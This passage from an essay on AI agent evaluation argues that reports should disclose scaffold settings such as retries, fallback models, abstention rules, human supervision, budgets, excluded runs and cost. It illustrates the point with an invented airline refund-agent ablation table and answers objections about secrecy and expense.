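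Zhang, Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to measure how a scaffold behaves after an error. Their recovery rate is the chance that an agent gets back to useful work within a set number of steps after an error is detected. They recommend reporting it for 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps, since an agent that always recovers eventually may still waste many steps. They also propose measuring how much relevant material stays in the context and how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model. They have not yet measured any of these.

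### A reporting list

The following list keeps the settings that most affect reliability and adds the missing counts. It omits the model version and its reasoning effort, on the assumption that the evaluator already reports them.

| Report | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, version, and settings for instructions, tools and context | Crediting the model with a gain from the scaffold |
| Retry limits at each layer, including the evaluation harness | Crediting the agent with recoveries by the test software |
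| Checker, and whether it uses the benchmark's own grader | Reading the best of several attempts as a single attempt |
| Fallback models, and the share of runs that used them | Crediting one model with another's answers |
| Abstention rule, with right, wrong and abstained runs counted separately | Mistaking a more selective agent for a more capable one |
| Human role and intervention rate, per run and per action | Expecting the same results without the person |
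| Time and token budgets, and the share of runs that reached them | Mistaking slow servers for a weak model |
| Machine limits, and whether exceeding them ends the run | Mistaking a lack of memory for a lack of ability |
| Runs per task | Treating luck as a real difference, or comparing consistency scores from different numbers of runs |
| Excluded and repeated runs, with reasons | Raising the score by dropping failures |
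| Cost per run, including failed runs and staff time | Overlooking what a higher score costs |

An evaluation should report the scaffold's version and settings as well as its name, because submissions to SWE-bench Verified with the same named scaffold and model had very different scores.

An evaluation should report cost separately because readers can't infer it from the scaffold. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one cut GPT-5.4's cost by a third, from $34.19 to $23.05, but raised GLM-5.1's by 71%, from $12.54 to $21.39.

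ARC Prize has a sensible policy of disclosing when it leaves out results for a reasoning effort level and explaining why. This can happen at high effort, where some tests never finish because of timeouts that retries can't fix.

### A completed report

Suppose an airline tests its refund agent on 100 practice requests, with real supervisors making the approvals. All names and numbers here are invented. Its report could start with the settings:

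| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, version of 1 October, high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | RefundDesk 2.3.1, which summarises the conversation when the context window is 60% full |
| Retries | Two for model calls and database queries; none for payments, whole tasks or in the evaluation harness |
| Checker | A fixed rule compares the refund with the fare before payment; separate code grades the run |
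| Fallback | Model Y takes over if Model X stays unavailable; used in 3% of runs |
| Abstention | The agent passes the request to staff if the booking and the policy conflict; 10% of runs |
| Human role | A supervisor approves or rejects refunds above $500; asked in 22% of runs, rejected 6% |
| Budgets | 10 minutes, excluding waits for the supervisor, and 200,000 tokens; 2% of runs reached a limit |
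| Machine | Two processor cores and 4 GB of memory; exceeding the memory limit ends the run, but none did |
| Runs | Five per request in each version |
| Excluded runs | Four, repeated after the simulated customer crashed |
| Cost | $0.40 per run, plus an average of 26 seconds of a supervisor's time |

The airline then switches off one feature at a time, and finally all four. "Not completed" covers abstentions, rejections and runs that reached a limit:

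| Version | Right | Wrong | Not completed | pass^5 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 78% | 4% | 18% | 60% | $0.40 |
| No retries | 72% | 5% | 23% | 41% | $0.37 |
| No fallback model | 76% | 3% | 21% | 54% | $0.39 |
| No abstention rule | 81% | 10% | 9% | 62% | $0.42 |
| No supervisor | 80% | 8% | 12% | 64% | $0.40 |
| None of the four | 72% | 16% | 12% | 40% | $0.38 |

The table shows that the four features raise the share of right results by 6 points, cut wrong results from 16% to 4%, and raise pass^5 from 40% to 60%. If the airline published only the share of right results, readers would not see the other two improvements. Retries account for most of the gain in pass^5, while the abstention rule and the supervisor prevent most of the errors.

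The effects of separate features don't simply add up. Removing them one at a time changes the share of correct results by −6, −2, +3 and +2 points, a total of −3, but removing all four lowers it by 6. Without retries, for example, the fallback model handles more failed calls. The airline should also publish margins of error. If the margin on each change is about 4 points, only the 6-point drop from removing retries is clearly larger than chance.

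### Objections

Companies that sell their scaffolds may want to keep the workings secret, but they can report a limit of three attempts, or a fallback in 3% of runs, without publishing any code. OpenAI named the two settings behind its ARC-AGI-3 score, and for one coding benchmark it published an instruction it added for Astra. Some details should stay secret, such as the exact rules of a safety filter, because attackers could use them. The developer can still report how often the filter acted.

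If a company won't disclose even that much, an evaluator can publish the product's score beside the same model's score in an open reference scaffold, much as ARC Prize does with its two results. The difference shows how much the product adds in total, but not which feature is responsible. The reference scaffold may also work poorly with some models, so a large gap doesn't prove the product is unusually good.

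Scaffolds also change quickly, so even a detailed report may describe software that customers can no longer get. A version number still makes an old result more useful, because readers can tell that it is old. Terminal-Bench gives each task a version so that results can be reused, regraded or rerun after a change, and evaluators could version scaffolds the same way. If a company updates its service without changing the version number, the dates of the runs are the best substitute.

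Disclosure can't stop a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing the best result, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring the final scaffold on separate tasks helps. The Network recommends listing discarded settings, which shows readers how many versions the developer tried.

The most practical objection is the expense. Listing the settings takes almost no extra work, since the evaluator has to choose them anyway. But switching features on and off requires more runs. Testing the airline's six versions takes 3,000 runs, about $1,180 in model fees and around 15 hours of supervisors' time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues paid only $216 for 1,800 runs in their comparison of three models and three scaffolds.

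Evaluators can save money by counting how often each feature is triggered before testing the agent without it. If a fallback takes over in 3% of runs and doesn't affect the others, removing it can't change the success rate by more than 3 points, apart from random variation, so that test can wait. On ARC-AGI-3, five runs of Astra at maximum effort in the Standard scaffold would cost about $130,000. An evaluator who can't afford that can state that the score comes from one run and repeat a few of the games to estimate how much it varies.
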